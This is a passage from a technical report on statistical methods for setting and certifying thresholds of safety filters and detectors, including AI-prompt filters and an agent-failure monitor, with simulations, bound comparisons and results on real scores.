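The pattern follows from the model that generated the scores. Let d be the separation between the two distributions, π the base rate and t the threshold. Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The filter accepts a share Φ(t) of the harmless cases and a share Φ(t − d) of the bad ones, so its selective risk is

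$$R(t)=\frac{\pi\,\Phi(t-d)}{\pi\,\Phi(t-d)+(1-\pi)\,\Phi(t)}.$$

To find the ideal threshold, set R(t) equal to the budget α and rearrange:

$$\frac{\Phi(t-d)}{\Phi(t)}=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

The left side rises from 0 towards 1 as the threshold goes up. The right side is 1 or more whenever the budget is at least as large as the base rate, so no threshold is too permissive and the plug-in rule cannot violate the budget. This accounts for the two lowest violation rates in the audit. Messoudi and Mansar found a similar pattern with real scores: the plug-in rule violated the budget in 83% of settings at a 5% budget and in 26% at a 50% budget. The base rate in most of their test sets is close to 50%.

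When the budget is below the base rate, the ideal threshold has to reject some cases, and how many it can accept depends heavily on the base rate. The next table uses the 5% budget and 200 calibration cases.

| Base rate | Cases accepted by the ideal threshold | Bad cases among them | Bad share just past the ideal threshold | Chance that the ideal threshold looks safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 172 | 8.6 | 21% | 52% |
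| 0.3 | 69 | 3.5 | 11% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 23 | 1.2 | 9% | 60% |

As the base rate rises, two things get worse. First, the decision rests on fewer bad cases. At base rate 0.5, the team should expect 1.2 bad cases below the ideal threshold, and in 31% of calibrations it will find none. The count is right on average, but small counts are skewed. Samples with too few bad cases are more common than samples with too many, but those with too many are off by more. This skew alone raises the chance that the ideal threshold looks safe from about 50% to 60%.

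The search raises the violation rate further, and the fourth column shows why it does so more at high base rates. At base rate 0.1, 21% of the cases just past the ideal threshold are bad, four times what the budget allows, so the bad share in the sample climbs quickly and rarely falls back within budget. At base rate 0.5, only 9% of those cases are bad. A run of ten or fifteen harmless cases is then quite likely, and each such run can bring an unsafe threshold back within budget.

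Treating the list of cases past the ideal threshold as a random walk gives violation rates of roughly 50%, 60% and 70% for the three base rates. The simulated rates of 49% and 70% agree well with this. The simulated 73% at base rate 0.3 is about two and a half standard errors above the predicted 60%. A gap that large would be unusual in a single setting but is not extraordinary among nine, and the long-run rate there is probably closer to 60%.

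Zhou and Wang do not report the size of the excess in this simulation, but the average acceptance rates allow a rough estimate. At base rate 0.3, the plug-in rule accepted 40% of cases on average, and a threshold that accepts 40% of the population has a realised risk of 6.0%. At base rate 0.5, it accepted 17%, which corresponds to a risk of 6.9%. Individual calibrations vary considerably around these values.

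Relaxing the budget lowers the violation rate towards one half because more bad cases fall below the ideal threshold. At base rate 0.5, the expected number of these cases rises from 1.2 with a 5% budget to 4.9 with 10% and 18 with 20%, while the simulated violation rate falls from 70% to 58% and 54%. A larger calibration set should have the same effect, since the number of bad cases grows in proportion to its size. Under this model, violation rates of 70% occur with small samples and tight budgets, and they fall to about one half with more data, as they do for false-positive budgets.

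### Weaker and stronger scores

A detector that separates the two classes poorly has few regions where it can safely accept anything. The table shows results for different levels of separation, with the base rate fixed at 0.3 and the budget at 5%.

| Separation d | AUC | Acceptance rate, ideal threshold | Expected bad cases among those accepted, of 200 | Bad share just past the ideal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
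| 3 | 0.98 | 71% | 7.1 | 53% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 55% | 5.5 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 35% | 3.5 | 11% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 8.8% | 0.9 | 7.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.007% | below 0.001 | 5.6% |

With an AUC of 0.98, the bad share rises sharply just past the ideal threshold, so few looser thresholds can pass by chance, and the violation rate is close to one half. In the bottom row, the ideal threshold accepts only about 7 cases in 100,000, so in practice no safe threshold exists. A team would need around 270,000 calibration cases to have 20 below the ideal threshold.

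The plug-in rule nevertheless returns a threshold nearly every time. It returns one whenever the lowest-scoring calibration case is harmless, because a bad share of 0 out of 1 is within any budget. With 200 calibration cases, this happens in about 91% of samples. Almost every threshold it returns is unsafe, so the violation rate is about 90%. Most of these thresholds accept fewer than 20 calibration cases, none of them bad. A threshold that accepts 4% of the population has a realised risk of about 12%, more than twice the budget.

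More data hardly lowers the violation rate when the score is this weak. With 2,000 calibration cases, the lowest-scoring one is even more likely to be harmless, and the violation rate stays around 90%. The excess shrinks, though, because the rule accepts a smaller share of cases at the bottom of the score range, where bad cases are rarer. The violation rate would fall only if the sample were large enough to contain a fair number of cases below the ideal threshold.

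Some teams require a minimum number of accepted cases before they consider a threshold; Brom and Weigang use 20. In the AUC 0.64 example, that minimum would stop the rule from returning a threshold in most samples, which would greatly lower the violation rate. But about one sample in five would still contain at most one bad case among the 20 lowest scores, and nearly all the thresholds that passed would be unsafe. Brom and Weigang describe this selection effect for a rule that uses a Bayesian lower bound on accuracy. When thresholds seldom qualify, the ones that do come mostly from samples that happened to be favourable. A threshold from a weak detector is therefore less reliable than its error rate on the calibration set suggests, even if that rate is zero.

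An AUC of 0.64 is not a contrived value. The scores that Zhou and Wang used to detect machine faults are about that weak.

Unlike scores in the normal model, real scores often include a cluster of bad cases at the bottom of the range, such as harmful requests in a language the filter handles poorly. Selective risk then may not rise steadily with the threshold, and a strict threshold can be less safe than a permissive one. Tied scores also leave fewer thresholds to search. The model can show whether base rate and separation raise or lower the violation rate, but it can't give the rate for a particular filter.

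### The same simulation with a false-positive budget

If Zhou and Wang had set the 5% limit on false positives, the separation between the score distributions would not have affected the violation rate, and the base rate would have affected it only by changing the number of harmless cases in each sample. The binomial formula gives the violation rate in that case.

| Base rate | Harmless cases among 200 | Violation rate, 5% false-positive budget |
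|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 180 | 59% |
| 0.3 | 140 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 62% |

(In the simulation the number of harmless cases would vary from sample to sample, which brings the average rate closer to one half.)

Under a false-positive budget, a better score still helps because the filter catches more bad cases. With the false-positive rate at exactly 5%, a filter with separation 3 catches 91% of them, and one with separation 0.5 catches 13%.

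When the budget is on the miss rate, a low base rate can leave very few positive cases to calibrate on. *Examining the effect of evaluation sample size on the sensitivity and specificity*, a simulation study of COVID-19 tests, gives an example in which 5,000 people at a prevalence of 1% include about 50 who are infected. With a 5% budget, the plug-in rule would allow two misses among those 50. The violation rate would be 54%, and the realised miss rate would typically vary by about 3 percentage points between samples.

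### When the base rate changes after calibration

So far, the calibration cases and the future cases have come from the same population. A change in the base rate breaks this assumption, and we can calculate the effect exactly. For example, a filter might miss 5% of bad cases and accept 90% of harmless ones. If 10% of 1,000 cases are bad, it accepts 5 bad cases and 810 harmless ones, so its selective risk is 0.6%. If half are bad, it accepts 25 bad cases and 450 harmless ones, and its selective risk rises to 5.3%.

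The relation is easiest to see in odds, the number of bad cases per harmless one. With miss rate m and false-positive rate f,

$$\frac{R}{1-R}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{m}{1-f}.$$

The last factor depends only on the filter and is 0.05/0.90, or 1/18, in the example. The odds in each accepted group are therefore one eighteenth of the odds in the population it came from. If the operator's budget is 1%, the filter is well within it at a base rate of 10% and exceeds it once the base rate passes 15.4%.

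The effect can easily exceed the total effect of sampling error. Suppose a team in Zhou and Wang's simulation had unlimited data at a base rate of 0.1 and set the ideal threshold, so that the realised selective risk was exactly 5%.

| New base rate | Selective risk at the same threshold |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.0% |
| 0.2 | 10.6% |
| 0.3 | 16.9% |
| 0.5 | 32.1% |

By comparison, the plug-in rule's typical excess from sampling error was a point or two. A certified rule would not have prevented this either, because its guarantee covers only future cases drawn like the calibration set. For a safety filter, an increase in the base rate is a realistic prospect: a new method for getting past the filter becomes public, and many more people start sending harmful requests. (New kinds of request would probably raise the miss rate as well, which makes the risk higher still.)

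A fall in the base rate lowers selective risk, but it also lowers the precision of the flags. In the example with the 5% miss rate, 90% of flagged cases are bad at a base rate of 50%, but only 51% are at a base rate of 10%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) describes a "prevalence threshold" for medical screening, the base rate below which precision falls much faster. An operator who sees reviewers rejecting more flags may raise the threshold, and will then have to lower it again if the base rate recovers.

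*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) reports the same problem across 30 image-analysis tasks, where decision rules tuned on development data did not carry over to data with a different base rate. If the base rate rises from 10% to 20%, the population odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, so the odds among accepted cases rise by a factor of 2.25, and the operator can look for a stricter threshold that compensates. This works as long as the miss rate and the false-positive rate at each threshold have stayed the same. It also requires an estimate of the new base rate, which is hard to get for an automatic filter because nobody reviews the cases it accepts. The operator has to label a random sample of current traffic, including some accepted cases, because a rise in flags alone could mean either more harmful requests or harmless ones that have begun to score higher.

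## Thresholds that carry a statistical guarantee, and what they cost

A certified rule compares the budget with an upper confidence bound, which is the error rate on the calibration set plus a margin in case that rate is low by chance. Certified rules differ in how they compute this margin and in how they account for testing many thresholds. The margin is small when there is plenty of data, but with little data it can be as large as the whole budget, and the rule then returns no threshold.

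### False-positive budgets: the umbrella algorithm

The Neyman–Pearson umbrella algorithm of Tong and colleagues uses the binomial formula for the violation rate to set the threshold. The operator chooses a budget α and a tolerance δ.

1. Split the harmless cases at random into two halves, and train the scorer on one half together with the harmful cases. (An operator who already has a trained scorer can keep all the harmless cases for the next step.)
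2. Score the n harmless cases in the other half and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For each rank k, compute the violation rate of a threshold placed at the k-th smallest score:

$$v(k)=\Pr\big(\text{Binomial}(n,\alpha)\le n-k\big).$$

4. Use the smallest k for which v(k) is at most δ. If even the highest score fails, return no threshold.

The guarantee is that at most a fraction δ of repeated calibrations will give a false-positive rate above α. It holds for any scorer and any distribution of scores, as long as the harmless cases are drawn independently from the population the filter will be used on. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that exchangeability alone is enough to bound the average false-positive rate across calibrations, but not enough for this guarantee. Tong and colleagues also offer a version that repeats the split several times and takes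 a majority vote, but their proof covers only a single split.

Suppose there are 100 harmless calibration scores and both α and δ are 5%. The threshold with a true false positive rate of exactly 5% has no calibration scores above it in 0.6% of samples, exactly one in 3.1% and exactly two in 8.1%. Choosing a threshold that leaves one score above it therefore violates the 5% budget in 0.6 + 3.1 = 3.7% of samples, which is within the tolerance δ. Leaving two raises the violation rate to 11.8%, which exceeds δ, so the certified threshold is the second-highest harmless score. The plug-in rule would leave five scores above the threshold and violate the budget 62% of the time.

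Thresholds that carry a statistical guarantee catch fewer harmful cases. The table applies the same 5% budget and 5% tolerance to calibration sets of different sizes. The last column gives the share of harmful cases caught at the average realised rate, using the score distributions from the simulation by Tong and colleagues (an AUC of about 0.92).

| Harmless calibration cases | Scores left above the threshold | Average false-positive rate | Harmful cases caught |
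|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 1.7% | 45% |
| 100 | 1 | 2.0% | 48% |
| 200 | 4 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 3.9% | 59% |
| 10,000 | 463 | 4.6% | 63% |
| Unlimited | | 5.0% | 64% |

Certification lowers this filter's detection rate by about 5 percentage points with 1,000 harmless cases and about 1 point with 10,000. Harmless traffic is usually easy to collect, so for most false-positive budgets of around 5%, the guarantee lowers detection only slightly.

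### The smallest sample that can certify anything

The best result a calibration set can give is no errors at all. Suppose a threshold's true error rate is exactly α. The chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is then (1 − α)ⁿ, and it is lower still if the true rate is higher. A certified rule can accept the threshold only if this chance is at most δ:

$$(1-\alpha)^n\le\delta\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

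(The inequality changes direction because log(1 − α) is negative.)

| Budget | Tolerance 10% | Tolerance 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

At a tolerance of 5%, the minimum number of cases is close to 3 divided by the budget. (The preprint by Tong and colleagues swaps the values 29 and 45.) Only cases of the relevant kind count, which for selective risk means the accepted ones. If 1% of traffic is harmful, collecting 59 harmful cases means labelling about 5,900 random ones.

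Gao met this limit with a monitor for a web-browsing AI agent. The monitor reads the internal activations of the agent's language model before each action and predicts whether the task will fail. Its AUC was 0.874 on ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark of tasks in business software. But the calibration set contained only 23 independent negatives, each a template covering several similar tasks. With a 5% tolerance, Gao needed 59 for a false-positive budget of 5% and 29 for 10%, so the procedure returned no threshold for either. Without a threshold, the monitor raised no alarms on the test set, which Gao reports as an abstention rather than a false-positive rate of zero.

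At a 5% tolerance, 23 cases can certify a budget no lower than 12.2%. At a 10% tolerance, they would have been enough for the 10% budget, which needs 22. But Gao had fixed the tolerance in advance, and loosening it after seeing the sample would have undermined the guarantee.

Tong and colleagues give an example where nobody can collect more cases. Their data on state-led mass killings contain 6,365 observations, only 60 of which preceded the start of a killing. They want to limit how often these 60 are missed. The split leaves 30 of them for setting the threshold, too few for a 5% budget at either tolerance in the table. At a tolerance of 10%, they suggest a budget of about 20% for missed killings to keep false alarms below 40%.

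### Three upper bounds for selective risk

Selective risk is estimated from the accepted calibration cases. Suppose a threshold accepts k cases and x of them are bad. Zhou and Wang compare three ways to compute an upper bound on the true share of bad cases among those accepted. For now, assume the threshold is fixed in advance, so the bound may fail with probability δ.

Hoeffding's bound adds a margin that depends only on the number of accepted cases:

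$$\frac{x}{k}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2k}}.$$

It is valid for any loss between 0 and 1, but it allows for the widest possible spread of outcomes. For a yes-or-no error, that spread occurs when half the cases are errors. If the true share is near 5%, the counts vary much less, so the margin is far wider than necessary.

The Clopper–Pearson bound uses the binomial distribution directly. It is the highest bad share at which a count of x or fewer would still have probability δ, and a formula gives it as a quantile of the beta distribution:

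$$\text{Beta}^{-1}(1-\delta;\;x+1,\;k-x).$$

It applies only to yes-or-no errors. The umbrella algorithm uses the same calculation for false positives.

The betting bound comes from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*. Imagine a gambler who wants to disprove the claim that the true bad share is R or more. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each accepted case in turn, winning a little if it is harmless and losing more if it is bad. With xᵢ equal to 1 for a bad case and 0 for a harmless one, and a stake νᵢ chosen before seeing case i, the wealth after t cases is

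$$K_t(R)=\prod_{i\le t}\bigl(1-\nu_i(x_i-R)\bigr).$$

If the claim is true, no bet is favourable on average, and the chance that the gambler's wealth ever exceeds 1/δ is at most δ. Wealth above 1/δ is therefore good evidence against the claim. The bound is the lowest R that the gambler can reject in this way.

For a budget of 10% and a tolerance of 10%, the wealth has to pass 10. At a constant stake of 1, each harmless case multiplies it by 1.1, so 25 harmless cases in a row are enough. Clopper–Pearson needs only 22, but the betting bound also works for graded losses, such as a severity score between 0 and 1. The cases must come in random order, because betting on them in order of score would let the gambler exploit the ordering and invalidate the guarantee.

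Zhou and Wang compared the three upper bounds on samples of 200 with a true bad share of 10% and a tolerance of 5%. The bounds averaged 18.7% for Hoeffding, 15.6% for betting and 14.3% for Clopper–Pearson.

### Paying for the search

Each of these bounds may fail with probability δ at one threshold fixed in advance. A rule that computes it at many thresholds and picks the most permissive one that passes has many chances to be wrong. (False-positive budgets escape this problem.)

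The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed failure probability, δ, equally among the candidate thresholds. Zhou and Wang treat each of their 200 calibration scores as a candidate, so with δ = 10% each bound may fail with probability at most 0.05%. The correction is valid but stricter than necessary, because the bounds at neighbouring thresholds mostly fail together.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) tests the hypothesis that a threshold's risk is above the budget, and the threshold passes if that hypothesis is rejected. In one of the paper's methods, fixed-order testing, the operator lists the thresholds before seeing the calibration data, usually from strictest to most permissive, tests each at the full tolerance δ and stops at the first one that fails. An unsafe threshold can be certified only if the first unsafe one on the list passes its test, which happens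 with probability at most δ, however long the list is. Any order is valid if the operator fixes it in advance, and the risk need not rise steadily with the threshold.

Messoudi and Mansar use this method with an exact binomial test. Here is an invented example with 400 calibration cases, five thresholds, a 10% limit on selective risk and a 10% tolerance. The last column shows the probability of finding so few bad cases if the true risk were exactly 10%.

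| Threshold | Accepted | Bad among them | Bad share | Probability if the risk were 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| 0.2 | 110 | 5 | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| 0.3 | 160 | 10 | 6.3% | 6.7% |
| 0.4 | 210 | 18 | 8.6% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 260 | 26 | 10.0% | 55% |

For the first row, the probability of no bad cases in 60 is 0.9⁶⁰ = 0.0018, and the probability of exactly one is 60 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵⁹ = 0.0120. The total, 1.4%, is below the 10% tolerance, so the threshold passes. The next two thresholds also pass. At 0.4 the probability is 29%, which is above the tolerance, so the procedure stops. It returns a threshold of 0.3, which accepts 40% of cases and has a Clopper–Pearson bound of 9.5%.

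On the same data, the plug-in rule would give a threshold of 0.5 and accept 65% of cases. Under Bonferroni, a threshold would qualify only if the probability in its row were at most 2%. Only 0.1 meets that limit, and it would accept 15% of cases. Hoeffding's bound is above 14% at all five thresholds, so none would qualify under it, even without a correction for searching over several thresholds.

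The first threshold on the list must accept enough cases to be able to pass the test. A first threshold of 0.02 that accepted only 15 cases would fail even if none of them were bad, because there would be a 21% chance (0.9¹⁵) of seeing no bad cases even if the true rate were 10%. The procedure would then stop without certifying any threshold. Messoudi and Mansar therefore build their list from separate data. *Learn then Test* also allows several starting points, with the tolerance split between them.

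The guarantee limits how often a calibration certifies an unsafe threshold, but not what share of certified thresholds are unsafe. If a detector is so weak that every threshold exceeds the budget, the rule with a 10% tolerance will return no threshold at least 90% of the time, but any threshold it does certify will be unsafe. The guarantee no longer holds if a team recalibrates a weak detector until a threshold passes and reports only that attempt.

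### How much the certified rules accept

For a detector that makes no errors at all, there is a simple comparison. The number of accepted cases needed to certify a budget α, if each threshold may fail with probability δ′, is

$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{2\alpha^2}\ \text{(Hoeffding)},\qquad \frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\ \text{(Clopper–Pearson)}.$$

Zhou and Wang calculate that, for 200 candidates and a 10% tolerance, certifying a 10% budget requires 380 accepted cases with Hoeffding's bound and 73 with Clopper–Pearson. A 5% budget requires 1,520 and 149, respectively. A team with 200 calibration cases that uses Hoeffding's bound therefore can't certify a 10% budget, even for a perfect detector. Much of the Clopper–Pearson requirement comes from the Bonferroni correction, and fixed-order testing reduces it from 73 to 22 for the 10% budget.

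The next table gives the average acceptance rates in Zhou and Wang's simulation, which used 200 calibration cases and an AUC of 0.86. The last column shows the acceptance rate possible with unlimited data.

| Base rate | Budget | Hoeffding | Clopper–Pearson | Betting | Ideal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 0% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 85.9% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0% | 54.5% | 49.4% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 76.2% | 98.7% | 96.9% | 100% |
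| 0.3 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 57.0% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 0% | 48.1% | 43.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0% | 4.3% | 2.6% | 45.1% |

In the other three settings, all with budgets of 5% or 10%, none of the rules certified anything. The choice of bound matters a great deal when the budget is loose, but 200 cases are too few for any of the rules when it is tight.

*Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (Basu, 2026) compares nine types of bound on a different problem. A personal assistant stores answers to common requests, and a small classifier decides which stored answer fits a new request. If the classifier isn't confident enough, the request goes to a large language model. The table shows the share of requests answered from storage on the MASSIVE data set, with 549 calibration cases, 100 candidate thresholds and a 10% tolerance.

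| Bound | Search correction | 1% budget | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Bonferroni | none | none | 73.8% |
| Hoeffding | fixed order | none | 51.5% | 94.0% |
| Clopper–Pearson | fixed order | 48.5% | 83.9% | 100% |
| Betting | fixed order | 6.0% | 83.9% | 96.0% |

Fixed-order testing shrinks Hoeffding's margin from 7.9 to 4.6 percentage points and reduces the data needed to certify a first threshold. In Basu's subsamples with a 10% budget, Hoeffding certified its first thresholds at 150 calibration cases with fixed-order testing and at 400 with Bonferroni. For yes-or-no errors, the table doesn't support Basu's conclusion that betting gives the tightest bounds, because Clopper–Pearson accepts more at budgets of 1% and 10% and the same at 5%. But on a smaller data set with 134 calibration cases, betting accepted 41.1% of requests at a 20% budget and Clopper–Pearson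 accepted 32.9%.

These acceptance rates don't predict results for selective risk. Basu's risk is the share of all requests that get a wrong stored answer, so a rule that answers half of all requests from storage could be wrong on 10% of those and still meet a 5% budget. Answering every request from storage had a risk of only 9.0% on the MASSIVE test data, so the 10% budget was easy to meet.

### Graded losses and guarantees on average

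Some errors vary in size. A program that outlines tumours in a scan can miss any fraction of the tumour, and an operator may want to limit the average fraction missed. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) extends certified thresholds to such losses. Its rule computes an upper bound on the average loss at each threshold, then chooses the most permissive threshold for which that bound, and the bound at every stricter threshold, is within the operator's limit. The true average loss at the chosen threshold is then within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ.

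The rule needs no correction for the search, but the loss must not rise as the threshold becomes stricter. The false-positive rate, the miss rate and the missed fraction of a tumour all meet this condition if "stricter" means the direction that reduces the error in question. Selective risk doesn't, because it can rise.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a less demanding rule. With n calibration cases, an average calibration loss of R̂(t) at threshold t and a largest possible loss of B, it picks the most permissive threshold that satisfies

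$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(t)+\frac{B}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

In effect, the rule adds one imaginary case with the worst possible loss. For 200 harmless scores and a 5% false-positive budget, the condition is (flags + 1)/201 ≤ 5%, which allows 9 flags. This is the split-conformal rank from the section on probability theory. With a 5% budget, the rule needs at least 19 cases, while a certified rule with a 5% tolerance needs at least 59.

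The rule is less conservative because it bounds only the average over repeated calibrations. In the tumour experiment, with 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10%, the missed fraction averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about 45% of the splits exceeded the limit. On another task, with 30,000 calibration images and a limit of 5%, the standard deviation was only 0.11 points, but by the same estimate nearly half the splits still exceeded the limit.

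Even the average loss can exceed the budget if raising the threshold sometimes increases the loss and sometimes reduces it. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to the largest possible loss, whatever the budget. The proof uses an artificial example, and the overshoot is usually far smaller for scores that rank cases sensibly.

Aldirawi and colleagues correct for this by lowering the rule's target by their worst-case bound on the average excess. They tested the correction on a program that finds objects in photographs, with a loss that penalised both missed objects and long lists of detections. They used calibration sets of 2,500 images, 200 candidate thresholds and a target of 0.33. The loss exceeded 0.33 on about 48% of test sets with the uncorrected rule and about 1% with the corrected one, while the average number of detections per image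 rose from 5.1 to 8.7. The proof assumes that the safest threshold meets the reduced target, which is about 0.29 here. The measured loss at that threshold was about 0.32, so the proof probably does not cover this result.

The correction is too large for strict budgets. For 1,000 cases and 100 thresholds, it is the 5.6 percentage points given earlier, which is more than an entire 5% budget.

### Are certified rules too cautious to use?

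An operator could object that a rule which often returns no threshold is of little practical use, and some evidence supports this objection. Messoudi and Mansar tested 47 combinations of model and data set, with calibration sets of 250 to 1,051 cases and a 10% tolerance. At a 5% budget on selective risk, they obtained a certified threshold for only 10 combinations (21.3%). Even at a 50% budget, 11 had none.

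Some of the caution is unnecessary because Hoeffding's bound with a Bonferroni correction is a poor choice for yes-or-no errors. Replacing it with Clopper–Pearson and fixed-order testing requires no extra data, but it doesn't solve everything. In Zhou and Wang's setting with a base rate of 0.3 and a 5% budget, none of their rules certified anything. Fixed-order testing at a 10% tolerance could start there with a threshold that accepts 45 of the 200 cases, but the threshold would pass only if all 45 were harmless. The true risk at that threshold is about 3%, so the chance of passing is roughly one in four.

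More labels make it easier to certify a useful threshold. In the same setting, about 950 calibration cases would give a roughly even chance of certifying a threshold that accepts 22% of traffic; the ideal threshold would accept 35%. Selective risk concerns only accepted cases, so instead of labelling all 950, the operator can get the same evidence from a random sample of about 210 cases below the candidate threshold, provided they chose that threshold beforehand. Separate guarantees for each kind of request require more labels. Basu tried to certify a threshold for each of the eight request types in MASSIVE and succeeded only for the largest, which had 167 calibration cases.

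Better scores help at least as much. If the detector's AUC rose from 0.86 to 0.92 in the setting above, the chance that the first 45 accepted cases are all harmless would rise from about one in four to two in three. At an AUC of 0.98, it would be 98%. Messoudi and Mansar saw a similar effect when they fine-tuned a small open model on about 10,000 labelled examples, which took 37 minutes on one graphics card. They could certify a threshold in 13 of 36 combinations of data set and budget before fine-tuning, and in 31 afterwards.

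A certified rule can also be less cautious than the rule it replaces. On WildGuardMix, a data set of prompts to AI assistants, Messoudi and Mansar set a 15% limit on selective risk for a commercial model called Jev, whose developer presents its scores as well-calibrated probabilities. Treating the scores as probabilities and setting the threshold at 0.15 accepted 68.7% of the harmless prompts. This left most of the allowed risk unused, which could be detected only with labelled data. The certified threshold accepted 96.8% of the harmless prompts, with a selective risk of 12.8% on the test set.

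The objection is strongest for selective risk with a strict budget and a few hundred labels, or for any budget on a rare event. But plug-in thresholds are least reliable in those cases, so the objection is a poor argument for using them there. Zhou and Wang say of weak detectors that "there is nothing to certify, and only NAIVE pretends otherwise". A team that needs a threshold anyway can use an uncertified one with a deliberate margin and describe its error rate as an estimate.

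Operators should also decide in advance what the system does when the rule returns no threshold. The right fallback depends on the error they are limiting. For selective risk, Messoudi and Mansar's fallback is to accept nothing, so a safety filter blocks every prompt and a document filter keeps every document. This is safe but may make the product unusable. For a false-positive budget, the fallback is to never raise an alarm, as in Gao's browser monitor. This meets the budget but catches no harm, so an operator who relies on the monitor for safety needs a different fallback, such as having people review a random sample of tasks until there are enough labels to certify a threshold.

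## Experiments on real detector scores when calibration and test data are drawn alike

Real scores have ties, clusters and irregular shapes that simulated normal distributions lack. Researchers can still make calibration and test data alike by randomly splitting one labelled data set. In experiments of this kind, the plug-in rule exceeded its budget about as often as the theory predicts, and certified rules seldom did. One exception was an email filter with a 1% false-positive budget that flagged 4.0% of harmless emails, far more than sampling error can explain.

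### Average miss rates match the formula

According to the theory, the shape of the score distribution does not affect the false-positive rate or the miss rate of a calibrated threshold. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides data to test this on real scores. Its detector takes a sentence and the passage it cites, and scores how likely the passage is to support the sentence. Citations with low scores go to a reviewer, so a miss is an unsupported citation that scores too high to be sent for review.

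They used 1,375 unsupported citations, made by pairing answers about research papers with the wrong passages. For each of four calibration sizes, they drew 1,000 random splits, set a threshold on the calibration cases and measured the miss rate on 200 other cases. They compared an uncorrected threshold, taken directly from the calibration scores, with one set by the split-conformal rank. The table shows the results for a 10% limit on the miss rate. The last two columns come from the binomial formula, because the published results are averages over splits.

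| Calibration cases | Average miss rate, uncorrected | Average miss rate, conformal | Predicted violation rate, uncorrected | Predicted violation rate, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15.2% | 7.8% | 76% | 27% |
| 50 | 11.9% | 10.0% | 62% | 43% |
| 100 | 10.8% | 9.9% | 58% | 45% |
| 200 | 10.4% | 9.9% | 56% | 47% |

All eight averages are within 0.2 percentage points of the theoretical values, and so are the eight for a 5% budget.

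The measured miss rate in the first row, 15.2%, is higher than the plug-in rule should give. With 25 calibration cases and a 10% budget, the rule can leave at most two unsupported citations unflagged, which gives an average miss rate of 11.5% on new data. The measured rate fits a threshold that leaves three unflagged, which is 12% of the calibration set and already over budget. The software probably rounded 22.5 to 22 when it chose the rank. Most of the excess in this row therefore seems to come from rounding rather than sampling.

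Goo and colleagues say that the gap between the two rules closes once the calibration set reaches about 200 cases. This is true of the averages, but at that size either rule would still exceed the budget in about half of calibrations. They acknowledge that the miss rate in an individual split can exceed the target, and advise calibrating on as much labelled data as possible.

### Coarse scores and a fourfold excess

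The formula assumes that no two scores tie. Language models prompted for a probability tend to output round numbers, so detectors built this way produce many ties. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) compared three email filters on public collections of phishing, spam and ordinary mail. One filter used BERT, a small language model, trained on the task. The other two prompted older general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, for the probability that an email was phishing.

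Each filter's threshold was chosen on a validation set with 1,705 harmless emails, with a target false-positive rate of at most 1%. For comparison, a conformal threshold was set on 2,000 other harmless emails. The test set had 3,911 harmless emails and 4,080 bad ones.

| Filter | Distinct scores | False-positive rate, validation threshold | False-positive rate, conformal threshold | Bad emails caught, validation | Bad emails caught, conformal |
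|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

Bad luck in the validation sample is very unlikely to explain Claude's 4.0%. A 1% limit allows 17 flags among the 1,705 validation emails. If the true rate is 4.0%, the expected number is 68, give or take 8, and the chance of seeing 17 or fewer is less than one in a trillion. The test set is noisy too, but even if the true rate were 3%, that chance would be less than one in ten million. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives a chance of about 4%, so bad luck is unlikely but possible.

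Ties alone can't explain the result either. A threshold that flags 4% of harmless test emails should flag about 4% of harmless validation emails too, so a rule that actually kept the validation rate within 1% would have rejected it. Under such a rule, ties make a filter flag fewer emails, because it has to flag all the emails with the same score or none of them.

The most likely explanation is a combination of tied scores and how the code treats scores equal to the threshold. Suppose that 14 of the 1,705 harmless emails score above 0.7 and another 54 score exactly 0.7. A program that sets the threshold to flag 1% of harmless emails would pick the 17th-highest score, which is 0.7. If the filter flags only scores above the threshold, it flags 14 emails, or 0.8%. If it also flags scores equal to the threshold, it flags 68, or 4.0%. These are the two false-positive rates in Claude's row. GPT-4o's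 row fits the same pattern, with 0.1% of harmless emails above the tied score and 1.5% at or above it. BERT has few ties, and its false-positive rate stayed within the 1% limit.

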